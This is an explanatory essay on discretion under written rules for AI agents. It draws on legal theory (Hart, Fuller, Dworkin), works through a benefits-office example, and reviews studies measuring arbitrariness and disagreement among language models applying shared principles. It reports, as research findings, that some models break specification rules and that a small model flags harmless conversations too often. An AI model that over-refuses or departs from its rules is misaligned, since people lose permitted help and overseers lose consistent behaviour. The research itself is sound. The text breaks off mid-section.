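# Discretion within Fixed Rules for Learned Agents, and How Variance in Their Decisions Is Measured

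## What it means for a learned agent to have discretion

A learned agent is a computer program that makes decisions or takes actions, and whose behaviour comes mostly from training on data rather than from instructions written for each situation. Many current agents run on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The people who deploy such an agent usually also give it rules in ordinary language, but those rules seldom settle every case. When they don't, the outcome depends on something besides the rules. Lawyers call choosing in such cases discretion, and they debated it long before the term was applied to software.

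Suppose a benefits office tells an agent to refuse any claim filed more than 30 days late unless there was good cause. The 30-day limit is a *rule*, because the office fixed the outcome in advance and the agent only has to count. "Good cause" is a *standard*, because the office left its meaning for whoever decides the case to work out. One claim arrives 41 days late from a woman who writes that she spent two weeks in hospital and afterwards couldn't find her pay records. Two weeks don't account for 41 days, and people in hospital often have phones, but she was ill and she did look for the papers. A careful officer could accept or refuse this claim and give decent reasons either way. The agent's *latitude* is the range of decisions that the instruction leaves open in a given case, and *discretion* is its act of choosing within that range. The agent has latitude over this claim, but it would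 have none if the claim were only 12 days late.

Real offices also use the phrase "good cause." The US Social Security Administration's *Good cause for missing the deadline to request review* (1980) covers late appeals and lists four things to consider, such as whether the agency misled the person and whether illness or poor English got in the way. It then gives nine examples, in a list that is expressly open-ended. Britain used a general test instead. According to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1974), the record of the UK Parliament, good cause was some fact that would probably have led a reasonable person of the claimant's age and experience to delay as the claimant did, given her health and the information she had or could have got. A later housing-benefit case, *CH 0996 2004*, used the same test, but good cause could backdate a claim by at most 52 weeks. These rules narrow the latitude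 in the hospital claim but don't remove it.

### Why written rules run out

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), H. L. A. Hart gave the example that legal theorists still use, a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into the public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates, a toy car or an aeroplane. Hart argued that people could not communicate with general words unless those words had some standard instances that nobody doubts. Around this core of settled meaning is a penumbra of cases that share some features with the standard instances and lack others. Hart later called this property of language open texture. The facts of a penumbral case don't settle whether the word applies, so someone has to decide and answer for the consequences. Deduction can't settle it either, because it can start only after someone has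 decided whether roller skates, for example, are vehicles.

Even the 30-day filing deadline has borderline cases. It can be unclear whether a claimant "files" on the day she posts the form or the day it arrives, and whether she has filed at all if she sent it in good faith to the wrong agency.

Hart thought this trouble went deeper than loose drafting, as Dajović recounts in *Hartʼs judicial discretion revisited*. People who write rules do not know every combination of facts that will come up, so they have not settled what they want in each. The benefits office wanted to close its books on time, and it also wanted not to punish people for bad luck. It never had to rank those aims until a claim set them against each other. If Hart is right, more precise wording helps only up to a point.

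Hart's opponent in the 1958 debate, Lon Fuller, attacked the idea of a core. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) describes Fuller as holding that the language of a rule can never determine a legal outcome by itself. Fuller's counterexample was a working military truck mounted in the park as a war memorial, which fits any dictionary definition of a vehicle but is hardly what the rule was meant to keep out. Hart later conceded that an agreed purpose can settle a case that the words leave open. Hart's distinction between core and penumbra still seems more useful for an office whose late claims are mostly easy, though Fuller's truck is a reason not to assume that a case is easy because the words fit.

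Courts narrow the penumbra as they decide cases. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024), which applies Hart's theory to AI, stresses that in his system precedents indicate how to resolve the next dispute on the same point. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) attributes a similar view to Hart and a stronger one to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, that the precedents matter and the general rules do not. Unless developers put earlier decisions into a language model's instructions or training data, the penumbra is as wide for the thousandth hospital claim as it was for the first.

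### Discretion, whim and licence

Hart also wrote an essay called *Discretion* for a Harvard seminar in 1956, but it was not published until 2013. Shaw, who found it in the library's archives, reads it in *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay* as placing discretion between arbitrary choice and the application of a clear rule. Someone who chooses a martini over a sherry because she likes martinis is not exercising discretion, and neither is someone who stands for the national anthem. Hart's own example was a young hostess deciding whether to lay the old silver knives, which are handsome but heavy and not very sharp. She wants a beautiful table and comfortable guests, but no principle ranks the two, and she can't be sure how either choice will turn out. People may later call her decision wise or sound, but it would be odd to call it correct.

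The essay distinguishes two ways discretion enters a legal system, and the late-claim instruction contains both. The office openly leaves "good cause" to judgement, which Hart called avowed discretion. It tried to lay down a rule with "filed", but the rule turned out to have a gap, and filling that gap involves tacit discretion. Dajović reports that Hart thought consistency with the rest of the law weighs heavily in tacit discretion and may count for very little in avowed discretion. This seems right for the benefits office. The office should decide once what "filed" means and stick to it, but two claims of good cause can differ in so many ways that the outcome of one may be a poor guide to the other.

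In *The Model of Rules* (1967), Ronald Dworkin distinguished weak from strong discretion as part of his argument against Hart's account of judges. Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give his examples of weak discretion. A sergeant ordered to pick his most experienced soldiers must use judgement to work out who they are, and a baseball umpire's call at second base stands because nobody can overturn it. The sergeant would have strong discretion only if his orders were to pick five men, with no standard for choosing them. Dworkin thought one could still criticise that sergeant for picking out of spite, but not for disobeying orders.

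"Good cause" gives the agent weak discretion. Some reasons count and others don't, so a decision can be wrong even though reaching it takes judgement. If no human reviews the refusals, the agent's decision is also final, but that finality comes from the office's procedure, not from the wording of the instruction. Strong discretion would require a different instruction, such as "accept any ten late claims a week". The agent's choice among the claims could then perhaps be unfair, but it could not be mistaken.

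Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, applied this vocabulary to machine learning. They study the annotators, human or algorithmic, who mark which of two model outputs is better so that developers can train on the result, and they call the latitude these annotators have "alignment discretion". They also warn that words like "act" and "behave" can mislead when applied to a process that turns inputs into outputs by statistical pattern matching. "Choose" can mislead in the same way. Saying that a language model has discretion means only that the rules left several outcomes open and the system produced one of them, which is a much weaker claim than saying that it exercised practical wisdom, as Hart's hostess did.

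### How one case gets several decisions

A language model generates its verdict on the hospital claim one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, rather than printing a stored one. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

Suppose that when the model reaches its verdict, it assigns probability 0.7 to "refuse" and 0.3 to "accept". A *run* is one execution of the same model on the same case with the same prompt, which is the text of instructions and facts the model receives. Over many runs, about seven in ten will end in refusal, and two separate runs will disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. Agents often write out reasoning before the verdict, so two runs can diverge much earlier, at a word as minor as "however". An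 operator can have the software always take the most probable word, which reduces the variation but doesn't reliably eliminate it.

These probabilities do not measure how much latitude the instruction gives the model. A model may assign 0.1 to "refuse" for the claim that is 12 days late, even though the instruction allows only one outcome, or assign 0.99 to one outcome when the instruction allows two.

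### Mean, variance and standard deviation

Say the office asks the agent to score the strength of the claimant's good cause from 0 to 10, and accepts claims that score 7 or more. Five runs on the hospital claim give 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10 (the numbers are invented). The *mean* is their sum divided by their number, 35 / 5 = 7. To get the *variance*, take each score's distance from the mean, square it, and average the squares:

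((−3)² + (−1)² + 0² + 1² + 3²) / 5 = 20 / 5 = 4

Squaring keeps the distances below the mean from cancelling those above it, but it leaves the variance in squared points. The *standard deviation* is the square root of the variance, which here is 2 points. Dividing by 5 gives the variance of these five scores. Someone using them as a sample to estimate the variance of all the runs the agent might produce divides by 4 instead and gets 5. The smaller divisor corrects for distances from a sample's own mean being slightly too small on average.

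With a cut-off at 7, three of the five runs accept the claim and two refuse it, so a spread of a couple of points decides whether the woman gets her money. Yes-or-no decisions have a variance too. If accepting counts as 1 and refusing as 0, and the probability of acceptance is p, the variance is p(1 − p). At p = 0.3 the variance is 0.21, half of the 0.42 above, because the chance that two independent runs disagree is always twice the variance.

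### What "model instance" can mean

The five scores came from five runs. The same arithmetic would apply to scores from five of the other things people call "instances" of a model, but the results would mean something quite different.

Only the random draw changes between runs, so the variance between them measures chance. A *deployed copy* is the same trained model installed in another place, such as a second branch of the benefits office. Copies may differ in their settings, hardware or surrounding software, and variance between them then means that a claimant's outcome depends on her branch. A *retrained twin* comes from repeating the training with the same data and recipe but a different random start. An office would rarely commission one, but twins are the most direct way to find out how much a decision depends on chance in training. A *version* is one release in a developer's series,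 and variance across versions helps show whether claims refused last year would still be refused after this year's update.

Or "instance" may mean a different model. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a test in which five models judged scenarios under 56 written rules for AI behaviour. On average, most of the models leaned towards broad readings, although some rules drew narrower ones. A rule about equality and fair treatment, and another about wanting only humanity's benefit, split the models in more than 85% of scenarios, though a scenario counted as split if even one model dissented. The figure doesn't measure how much any one model would vary from run to run. Similarly, an office could run its own model a hundred times on every claim and learn nothing about what a competitor's model would decide.

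### Wanted and unwanted variation

A standard is meant to produce some variation in decisions. If the agent scores the hospital claim at 7 and a claim from someone who forgot at 2, the difference reflects a relevant fact, and an agent that scored them the same would be useless. Variation is unwanted when it depends on something that should make no difference, such as whether the prompt reads "unless there was good cause" or "except where good cause existed", which instance handled the file, or the result of a random draw. Hart's distinction between discretion and whim is a fair guide here, since an officer can cite the hospital stay, but not the draw, as a reason for a decision.

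Wanted and unwanted variation are hard to separate because the same feature of a case can matter in one way and not in another. The Social Security Administration lists poor English among the things to consider when someone misses a deadline, since it may have kept the person from understanding the deadline. An agent that gives the excuse more weight for that reason is responding to a relevant fact. If the agent gives lower scores to clumsily written letters in general, the variation is unwanted, even though it follows the same feature.

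In the penumbra, variation between runs is unwanted even when neither decision is an error. If both outcomes of the hospital claim are defensible, two runs that disagree may each have produced an acceptable decision. But something has still gone wrong from the claimant's side, because another woman with the same facts got her benefit and the office can't give her a reason for the difference.

The agent with the lowest variance is not necessarily the best one for an office to use. An agent that refuses every claim more than 30 days late has a variance of zero on each case, but it ignores half of its instruction. Another might score the hospital claim at 2 in all five runs because it misread the dates and placed the claimant's discharge before the deadline. Its scores would also have a variance of zero, but they would be too low by however much the true strength of her case exceeds 2. Repeating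 the runs will never reveal either fault, so someone has to compare the decisions with the instruction and the file. The harm from skipping this check grows with use. Courts develop precedent case by case, with time for review and correction, as Buyl and colleagues point out, while a deployed model can repeat one reading across millions of interactions at once.

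## Measuring how much choice the rules leave

An agent's output seldom shows that it had a choice to make. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) describes a test in which five small and mid-sized language models received pairs of conflicting instructions with equal authority. The models often recognised the conflict when asked directly, but they rarely mentioned it while doing the task and frequently just followed one of the two instructions. So an office can't learn how much latitude its rules leave by reading the agent's letters to claimants. It could instead use either of two methods that researchers have tried: checking each case against each rule separately to see whether the rules give the same result, or giving several models the same rules to see whether their answers match.

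### Scoring each principle separately

Buyl and colleagues developed the rule-by-rule method for annotators who mark the better of two answers. Annotator a's mark, Pref_a, is 1 for the first answer, −1 for the second, and 0 for no preference. A judge compares the same two answers using only principle c and records Pref_c on the same scale. The product Pref_a × Pref_c is 1 if the annotator's choice fits the principle, −1 if it goes against it, and 0 if either mark is neutral.

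After the judge has applied every principle to a pair of answers, the pair falls into one of three classes. There is *consensus* if at least one principle supports one answer and none supports the other, *conflict* if each answer is supported by at least one principle, and *indifference* if no principle supports either. On this account, consensus leaves the annotator no discretion. Conflict requires meaningful discretion, because the annotator has to decide which principle prevails. Indifference leaves a choice that no one could explain or criticise by appeal to a listed principle, much like the choice of Dworkin's sergeant who may pick any five men. "Consensus" is a weaker condition than the word suggests, since one principle is enough if all the others are neutral.

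Suppose the benefits office breaks "good cause" into three principles: spare people who had bad luck, close the books on time, and go by the documents. An officer can accept a late claim (1) or refuse it (−1). Here are ten invented claims, all more than 30 days late, with one officer's decision on each. The bad-luck column is filled in as if the claimant's story were true. Claim 6 comes from the woman who was in hospital. She was ill, the books have closed, and the file holds no papers that prove or disprove her account.

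| Claim | Bad luck | Books | Documents | Class | Officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | consensus | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | consensus | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | −1 | consensus | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | 0 | consensus | −1 |
| 5 | 1 | −1 | 1 | conflict | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | −1 | 0 | conflict | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | −1 | −1 | conflict | −1 |
| 8 | 1 | −1 | 0 | conflict | 1 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | indifference | −1 |
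| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | indifference | 1 |

*Discretion arbitrariness* is the share of consensus cases in which the annotator goes against the consensus, leaving out cases where the annotator has no preference:

DA(a) = P(Pref_a × Pref_c = −1 for some c | consensus and Pref_a ≠ 0)

Four of the claims show consensus, and the officer went against it once, by refusing claim 2. Her arbitrariness is 1/4, or 25%.

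*Principle supremacy* describes what she does when principles conflict. It is the share of cases in which she sides with principle c, out of those where c and another principle c′ point in opposite directions:

PS(c over c′) = P(Pref_a × Pref_c = 1 | Pref_c × Pref_c′ = −1 and Pref_a ≠ 0)

Bad luck and the books conflict in claims 5 to 8. The officer favored bad luck in three of the four, so its supremacy over the books is 0.75, and the supremacy of the books over bad luck is 0.25. The documents conflict with the books only in claim 5 and with bad luck only in claim 7. She followed the documents both times, so their supremacy over each of the other two principles is 1. Buyl and colleagues call such a principle absolute, but two claims are weak evidence for that, so it is worth reporting the number of conflicts next to each supremacy value, as their tables do.

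With 21 principles there are 210 pairs to look at, so the method boils them down to one *priority weight* w per principle, in the way that chess federations boil match results down to Elo ratings. The difference between two weights predicts how often the annotator sides with one principle over the other:

PS(c over c′) ≈ σ(w_c − w_c′), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The fitting procedure picks the weights that make the observed choices most likely, and pairs that conflict often count for more. In symbols, it maximises the sum over all pairs of

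f × [PS × log σ(w_c − w_c′) + (1 − PS) × log σ(w_c′ − w_c)]

where f is how frequently c and c′ conflict. Absolute principles have an infinite weight and stay out of the fit. That leaves the officer with one difference to find, and σ(z) = 0.75 gives z = ln 3, about 1.1. Her ranking is documents, then bad luck, then books.

*Discretion discrepancy* is the normalised Kendall tau distance between two such rankings. When there are no ties, this is the share of principle pairs that the two deciders put in opposite orders. If the office's agent ranks bad luck first, documents second and books third, it reverses one of three pairs and the discrepancy is 0.33. The measure ranges from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for fully reversed ones. It does not reflect how strong a preference is. Someone who sides with bad luck over the books 51% of the time has the same ranking as someone who does so 99% of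 the time, but they will decide many claims differently.

### Why a longer list of principles doesn't remove the choice

An office that wants fewer indifferent claims might add a principle, such as going easy on people who have never filed late before. Suppose this describes claimants 3 and 9. Claim 9 moves from indifference to consensus, since one principle now supports accepting it. But claim 3, which had a consensus for refusal, becomes a conflict. The office goes from four consensus cases, four conflicts and two indifferent claims to four, five and one.

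By definition, adding a principle cannot remove a conflict, because the two opposed principles are still on the list, and it cannot create indifference. So as a list grows, the share of conflicts cannot fall and the share of indifferent cases cannot rise. The share of consensus cases can rise or fall.

Narrowing a principle has the reverse effect. If the office decides that closing the books matters only for large sums, and claims 4, 6 and 8 are small, then claims 6 and 8 become consensus cases for acceptance. Only the principle about closing the books had settled claim 4, so that claim becomes indifferent. The count is now five, two and three. The woman from the hospital gets a determinate answer, but only because the office decided how to treat small claims, which it could have done without any formulas. Buyl and colleagues think that in practice more principles are likely to bring more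 conflict, and more specific ones may bring more indifference.

A conflict rate depends on both the set of cases and the list of principles, so the rate for an office with three principles is not comparable with the rate for a dataset scored under 21.

### What two datasets showed

Buyl and colleagues applied the method to two public collections of human preferences. The first was HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, and they used its harmlessness portion, which has 2,354 test pairs. The second, PKU-SafeRLHF, has 16,422 test pairs and separate human labels for which answer is more helpful and which is safer. Neither collection came with a full list of principles, so they borrowed 21 seed statements from *Collective Constitutional AI*, an earlier project on writing a chatbot's principles with public input. Shortened examples include "be helpful", "avoid harm", "protect free speech" and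 "reject cruelty". For each principle, OpenAI's model GPT-4o judged which response adhered better, and it could also answer that neither did or that the principle was irrelevant. The researchers asked each question with the responses in both orders and discarded cases where the order changed the result, which were 0.7% of cases in HH-RLHF and 3% in PKU-SafeRLHF.

Principles conflicted in 15 to 20% of pairs. In one conflict, a user asked how to convince a friend that atheism is the way to go. One response was to ask whether it would help to understand how belief in God can be good for the friend, which GPT-4o counted as balancing both sides and avoiding harm. The other was to ask how the user wanted to persuade the friend, which GPT-4o counted as helpful and obedient. The human annotator and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the response about belief, while the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3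 preferred the other.

The next table shows each decider's arbitrariness and its discrepancy from the general human labels, both in per cent. Developers train a reward model to predict human preferences, then use it in place of people when training a language model. Buyl and colleagues trained the fine-tuned language models in the table against their own reward models.

| Decider | Arbitrariness, HH | Arbitrariness, PKU | Discrepancy, HH | Discrepancy, PKU |
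|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, general label | 28.9 | 14.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Humans, helpfulness label | – | 20.0 | – | 25.6 |
| Humans, safety label | – | 14.0 | – | 32.1 |
| Llama-3 8B reward model | 21.8 | 13.6 | 14.3 | 15.9 |
| Mistral-7B reward model | 22.9 | 13.1 | 20.5 | 16.1 |
| Most downloaded reward model | 21.0 | 18.3 | 28.4 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3 8B, fine-tuned | 67.3 | 50.3 | 71.2 | 51.9 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 9.1 | 60.1 | 43.9 | 48.2 |
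| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6 | 7.7 | 52.8 | 16.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3 | 6.9 | 36.6 | 22.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.7 | 0.9 | 35.1 | 25.1 |

A coin toss would score 50% on arbitrariness, so Llama-3 did worse than chance on HH-RLHF. Mistral scored 9% on one dataset and 60% on the other. These results are unlikely to reflect a consistent interpretation of the principles by either small model, and seem at least as likely to come from trouble with the question format. Excluding undecided cases also affects the scores, because a model that picks a response only when the pair is easy will look less arbitrary than one that always answers.

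When principles conflicted, the crowdworkers who labeled HH-RLHF most often favored rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech ranked near the bottom, as expected from data about harmlessness. No principle always took priority. Because the labels come from many people, a supremacy of 0.75 could mean that each of them wavers or that three-quarters of them always side with the same principle.

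The reward models ranked the principles fairly similarly to the humans they had learned from, but the language models did not learn this ranking. Llama-3's arbitrariness on HH-RLHF was 66.1% before training against its reward model and 67.3% afterwards. Buyl and colleagues conclude that this kind of training may not be enough to pass human discretion on to a language model. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because the training changes what a model writes, whereas in the test the model compared texts that another system had written. Training could improve a model's writing without changing how it compares texts.

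The human figure of 28.9% measures how often the crowdworkers' choices went against the 21 principles as GPT-4o applied them. Those principles came from elsewhere, and Anthropic had largely let the crowdworkers rely on their own intuitions about what is helpful and what is harmful. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), which discusses these results, suggests describing such choices as misreading or ignoring the text of the principles, but the crowdworkers hadn't been given that text. "Arbitrary" would be a much fairer word for the benefits agent, which has its instruction in the prompt.

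### A model as judge of what a principle requires

As Buyl and colleagues point out, GPT-4o produced the verdicts that define consensus, so its own scores (0.65% and 0.93% before rounding) show only that its overall preferences rarely clash with its verdicts under the separate principles. They don't show that it follows principles better than people do.

The distortion also affects the other rows of the table, because a decider will get a higher arbitrariness score if it reads the principles differently from GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 9.3% and the humans scored 28.9%, but some of that gap may exist only because language models resemble one another more than they resemble crowdworkers. Repeating the analysis with a different model as judge, or with human judges, would help to show how much.

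The method assumes an oracle that can tell which of two answers better respects a single principle. That is easy for a principle like "give the shorter answer", but Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what counts as cruelty already takes judgement. The office has the same problem with "spare people who had bad luck", since it has to decide whether losing one's pay records is bad luck. Splitting a standard into principles moves some of the latitude into how each principle is interpreted, which the count of conflicts doesn't measure.

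*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) gives some idea of how much the choice of judge matters. Five recent language models applied the same written criterion for prejudice to the same 301 passages, with sampling randomness set to its minimum. One judge found prejudice in 6.3% of the passages and another in 39.9%. Between two rounds, the researchers amended the criterion to stop judges from marking cut-off fragments as unclear. "Unclear" verdicts from the four judges that received the amendment fell from 101 to 27, but the share of passages that any judge marked as prejudiced changed by no more than 1.7 percentage points, so the judges still disagreed about as much as before.

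*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) reviews the use of language models as judges and cites evidence that they frequently rely on their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt. The obvious remedy, checking the judge against human labels, works worst where the rules leave a choice. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) finds that when instructions allow several correct ratings, the usual validation methods select a judge that performs 34% worse than the one selected by a method that accounts for this. Agreement among a panel of judges isn't a safe reason to trust them either. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter test, in which a valid judge keeps its verdict after an edit that doesn't affect the quality it is judging and changes it after a small edit that does. For example, a judge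 assessing whether a claimant had bad luck should keep its verdict if only her spelling changes, but should change it if her discharge date moves to before the deadline.

### Newer models under fixed principles

Buyl and colleagues tested language models from 2024 or slightly earlier, which their developers have since replaced. Nobody appears to have rerun the four metrics on current systems. The closest thing to a replication is *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026). In that study, six models, from GPT-4o to the small GPT-5.4-mini, derived principles from three preference datasets and then voted on which of two responses each principle supports. When two different models both considered a principle applicable, they chose the same response about 73% of the time, compared with 80.5% agreement when one model voted twice.

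A single model reversed roughly a fifth of its own votes, on a question where guessing would give 50% agreement. Changing the model added another seven or eight percentage points of disagreement. If GPT-4o's verdicts were about as unstable in the earlier study, some of the conflicts found there would have received a different verdict on another run.

Clifford and colleagues also held the principles fixed and changed how they were combined. A language model that received the whole list at once agreed with a simple majority count of the separate votes in only 73.4% of cases. The list didn't specify how to weigh its items, which is what priority weights describe. An automatic procedure for improving the principles raised this agreement to 78.4%. It made the principles less vague but more complicated, and agreement between models on whether a given principle applied fell slightly, from 82.8%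 to 80.9%.

### Disagreement among models as a sign of latitude

If a document settles what to do, models trained to follow it should do much the same thing. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) therefore used disagreement between models to look for places where OpenAI's Model Spec leaves the choice open. The Model Spec is a long public statement of how the company wants its models to behave.

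The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, language models wrote a user request in which the two values conflict, along with two versions of the request that each favoured one value. After filtering, more than 410,000 requests remained, about 300,000 of them clearly distinct. In one, the user asks whether an internet company should charge poor rural customers less than wealthy urban ones, a conflict between social equity and business effectiveness.

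Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favouring it, and the researchers had each model's answer matched to a point on the scale. Disagreement is the standard deviation of the models' scores for whichever of the two values gives the larger figure. Suppose five models score 6, 5, 2, 1 and 1 on equity and 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4 on business. Both means are 3. The variances are 22/5 = 4.4 and 2/5 = 0.4, so the standard deviations are about 2.1 and 0.6, and the disagreement is 2.1. The researchers set the threshold for high disagreement at 1.5, and at that level at least two models must be 3 or more points apart.

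At least one pair of models diverged significantly in over 220,000 of the 300,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged in over 70,000. These counts are weak evidence about any particular document, because the twelve models come from four companies that don't share one. Only the five OpenAI models were supposed to follow the Model Spec. For those five, three judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) read the entire Spec and decided by majority whether each answer complied. An answer failed if the judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

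| Share of 1,000 scenarios (%) | Random sample | High disagreement among OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| All five answers pass | 76.1 | 17.9 |
| Some pass and some fail | 22.8 | 77.0 |
| All five answers fail | 1.1 | 5.1 |

Zhang and colleagues consider the bottom row the most important. They argue that if five very different answers all fail, the Spec is probably at fault, since a clear document should have allowed at least one of them. All five answers failed in 0.7% of the scenarios where the models disagreed least and in 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. In many of the scenarios where all five failed, the instruction to assume that users have good intentions conflicted with the restrictions on dangerous information, so a model would breach the restrictions by helping and the instruction by refusing.

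Contradictory rules are a real defect, but they may leave the agent no permitted answer, whereas latitude means having several. The top row is the better guide to latitude because its answers differed widely and the judges accepted them all. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defence, all five models refused to explain how to make a firearm from household items. Some also suggested other ways of staying safe, while others only refused, and the Spec permitted both.

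In 77% of the high-disagreement scenarios, the judges thought that some models had followed the Spec and others hadn't (the middle row, which follows from the other two by subtraction). This is a problem for the whole approach because, if the judges were right, most strong disagreement came from models breaking a rule and relatively little from rules that left a choice.

The judges' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Claude 4 Sonnet marked 48.1% of 5,000 answers as failing, and o3 marked 35.5%. They disagreed, for example, about a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change at a parent's request. o3 passed it because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet treated the omission itself as a breach of factual accuracy. If one judge's objection is enough to fail an answer,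 the share of scenarios in which all five models fail rises from 9.7% to 49.4% in the range of highest disagreement. Zhang and colleagues checked the judges' disputes and attributed most of them to different interpretations rather than carelessness, which they take as further evidence that the Spec is ambiguous. The Spec may well be ambiguous, but then the compliance figures depend on the same ambiguous readings, and a fivefold change from a different voting rule is a good reason to use them only for rough comparisons.

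Agreement among models can also make the rules seem to leave less choice than they do. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Spec also tells them to present views from anywhere on a spectrum of opinion. Models from one company share much of their training, so they may all resolve a question the same way even if the Spec leaves it open.

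In a post under the same title, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add some limits. The values came from conversations with Claude, and Claude models did most of the disagreement scoring. Models also differ in their training data and methods, so gaps in a specification can't be the only reason they diverge. The experiment never altered the Spec to see whether disagreement changed. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) did alter its instructions while keeping the models fixed. A fuller specification, unlike rewording alone, cut the share of contested questions about the EU's AI Act by 30.9 percentage points, but it had no such effect on rules for agents. Zhang and colleagues built their scenarios to force a trade-off, so none of their percentages estimates how often ordinary users face one.

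OpenAI has since published a compliance test with newer models. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) used 596 mostly simple, everyday prompts and reports compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. The grader was GPT-5 Thinking, which also had the top score. This is a milder case of the GPT-4o problem, because every prompt came with a short, human-reviewed note on what compliance meant for that prompt. Guo and Wolfe found that grading was more accurate with these notes, although in theory the Spec should have been enough without them.

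Stronger models still disagree when they apply a shared set of rules. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the same detailed rules for labelling harmful conversations, and 191 disagreements remained. The researchers read a random sample and judged most of those cases truly ambiguous. The models had each cited a specific provision, but not the same one, and a human could choose between them only by bringing in a view from outside the rules about how suspicious to be of the user. The small GPT-5.4 Nano flagged too much in 93% of its disagreements with Opus, often because it matched a harmful keyword and skipped the exclusions right after it. An office that mistook these errors for latitude in the rules would end up rewriting a rule that was already clear.

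## When granting latitude helps and when it harms

An office that finds real latitude in its instruction can remove it or keep it. It could delete "unless there was good cause", but then every claim more than 30 days late would fail, whatever had happened to the claimant. It could instead keep the exception and let the agent decide, but the agent will sometimes misjudge what it reads. Both options lead to some wrong decisions, so the choice depends partly on how large the errors are under each.

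### Comparing the errors

The 30-day limit allows every claimant 30 days' lateness. An agent with latitude can in effect set a different allowance for each claimant. Suppose each claimant's circumstances excuse a particular number of days, and call that number the right answer. Under *squared loss*, the penalty for a decision is the square of its distance from the right answer. One decision that is 10 days out has a penalty of 100, the same as a hundred decisions that are each one day out.

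If everyone gets the same allowance, the best allowance is the average of the right answers, say 30 days. The expected loss is then the variance of the right answers around 30. We call this the ignored variance, V, because it comes from differences between claimants that the rule ignores.

The agent reads the file and picks a number for each claimant. Its decision equals the right answer, plus a constant bias b, plus a random error e that averages zero and has variance s². The expected loss is

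E[(b + e)²] = b² + 2b × E[e] + E[e²] = b² + s²

The middle term vanishes because e averages zero. Latitude therefore pays when b² + s² is less than V.

Suppose the right answers have a standard deviation of 6 days, so V is 36, and the agent's random error has a standard deviation of 4 days, so s² is 16. The rule's expected loss is then 36, while the agent's is 9 + 16 = 25 if it is 3 days too generous on average and 25 + 16 = 41 if it is 5 days too generous. The break-even bias is √(36 − 16) = √20, or about 4.5 days.

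A badly chosen rule has a bias of its own. If the office had set the allowance at 35 days when the average right answer was 30, the rule's mean squared error would be 36 + 25 = 61, and even the more generous agent would do better.

Noise is also easier to reduce than bias. An office can run a model four times on the same claim and average the results, which would be more tedious to do with four human officers. If the errors are independent between runs, s² falls from 16 to 4, and the loss of the agent with a bias of 5 falls to 29, below the rule's 36. More runs can bring the loss close to 25 but not below it.

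The formula can understate the agent's loss because it assumes that the agent responds fully to the differences between claimants. Suppose the agent moves only half as far from the average as it should, so that someone who deserves 42 days gets 36 before bias and noise. It then misses half of each deviation, which adds a quarter of V, or 9, to its loss. The agent with a bias of 3 now has a loss of 34, barely better than the rule. An agent that ignored the differences would have a loss of 61, since it would make all the rule's errors and add its own bias and noise.

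The office can choose between the rule and the agent separately for each kind of claim. Suppose it already has one fixed allowance for lost post and another for illness, and half the claims are of each kind. Lost post justifies nearly the same delay every time (V = 4), while the delay justified by illness varies a lot (V = 68). The average V is still 36. If the agent's loss is 25 on both, the office can keep the rule for lost post and give the agent latitude over illness, for an average loss of (4 + 25) / 2 = 14.5. Comparing the two for each kind of claim seems more useful than asking whether the agent is better than the rule overall.

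Measuring error this way requires a right answer, and in Hart's penumbra there may be several defensible ones. An office could ask a few experienced officers to decide a sample of claims independently and use their average, but it would then be measuring how far decisions differ from its own officers' habits. Squared loss also treats a day too many and a day too few as equally bad. An office that thinks it worse to turn away a sick woman than to pay someone who merely forgot would have to weight the two errors differently.

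### Latitude up to a limit

The office can also let the agent choose within bounds, an arrangement the economist Bengt Holmström analysed in *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984). In his model, a principal leaves a decision to an agent who knows more but wants something slightly different. The principal does not pay the agent for deciding well, and can control the agent only by restricting which decisions the agent may take.

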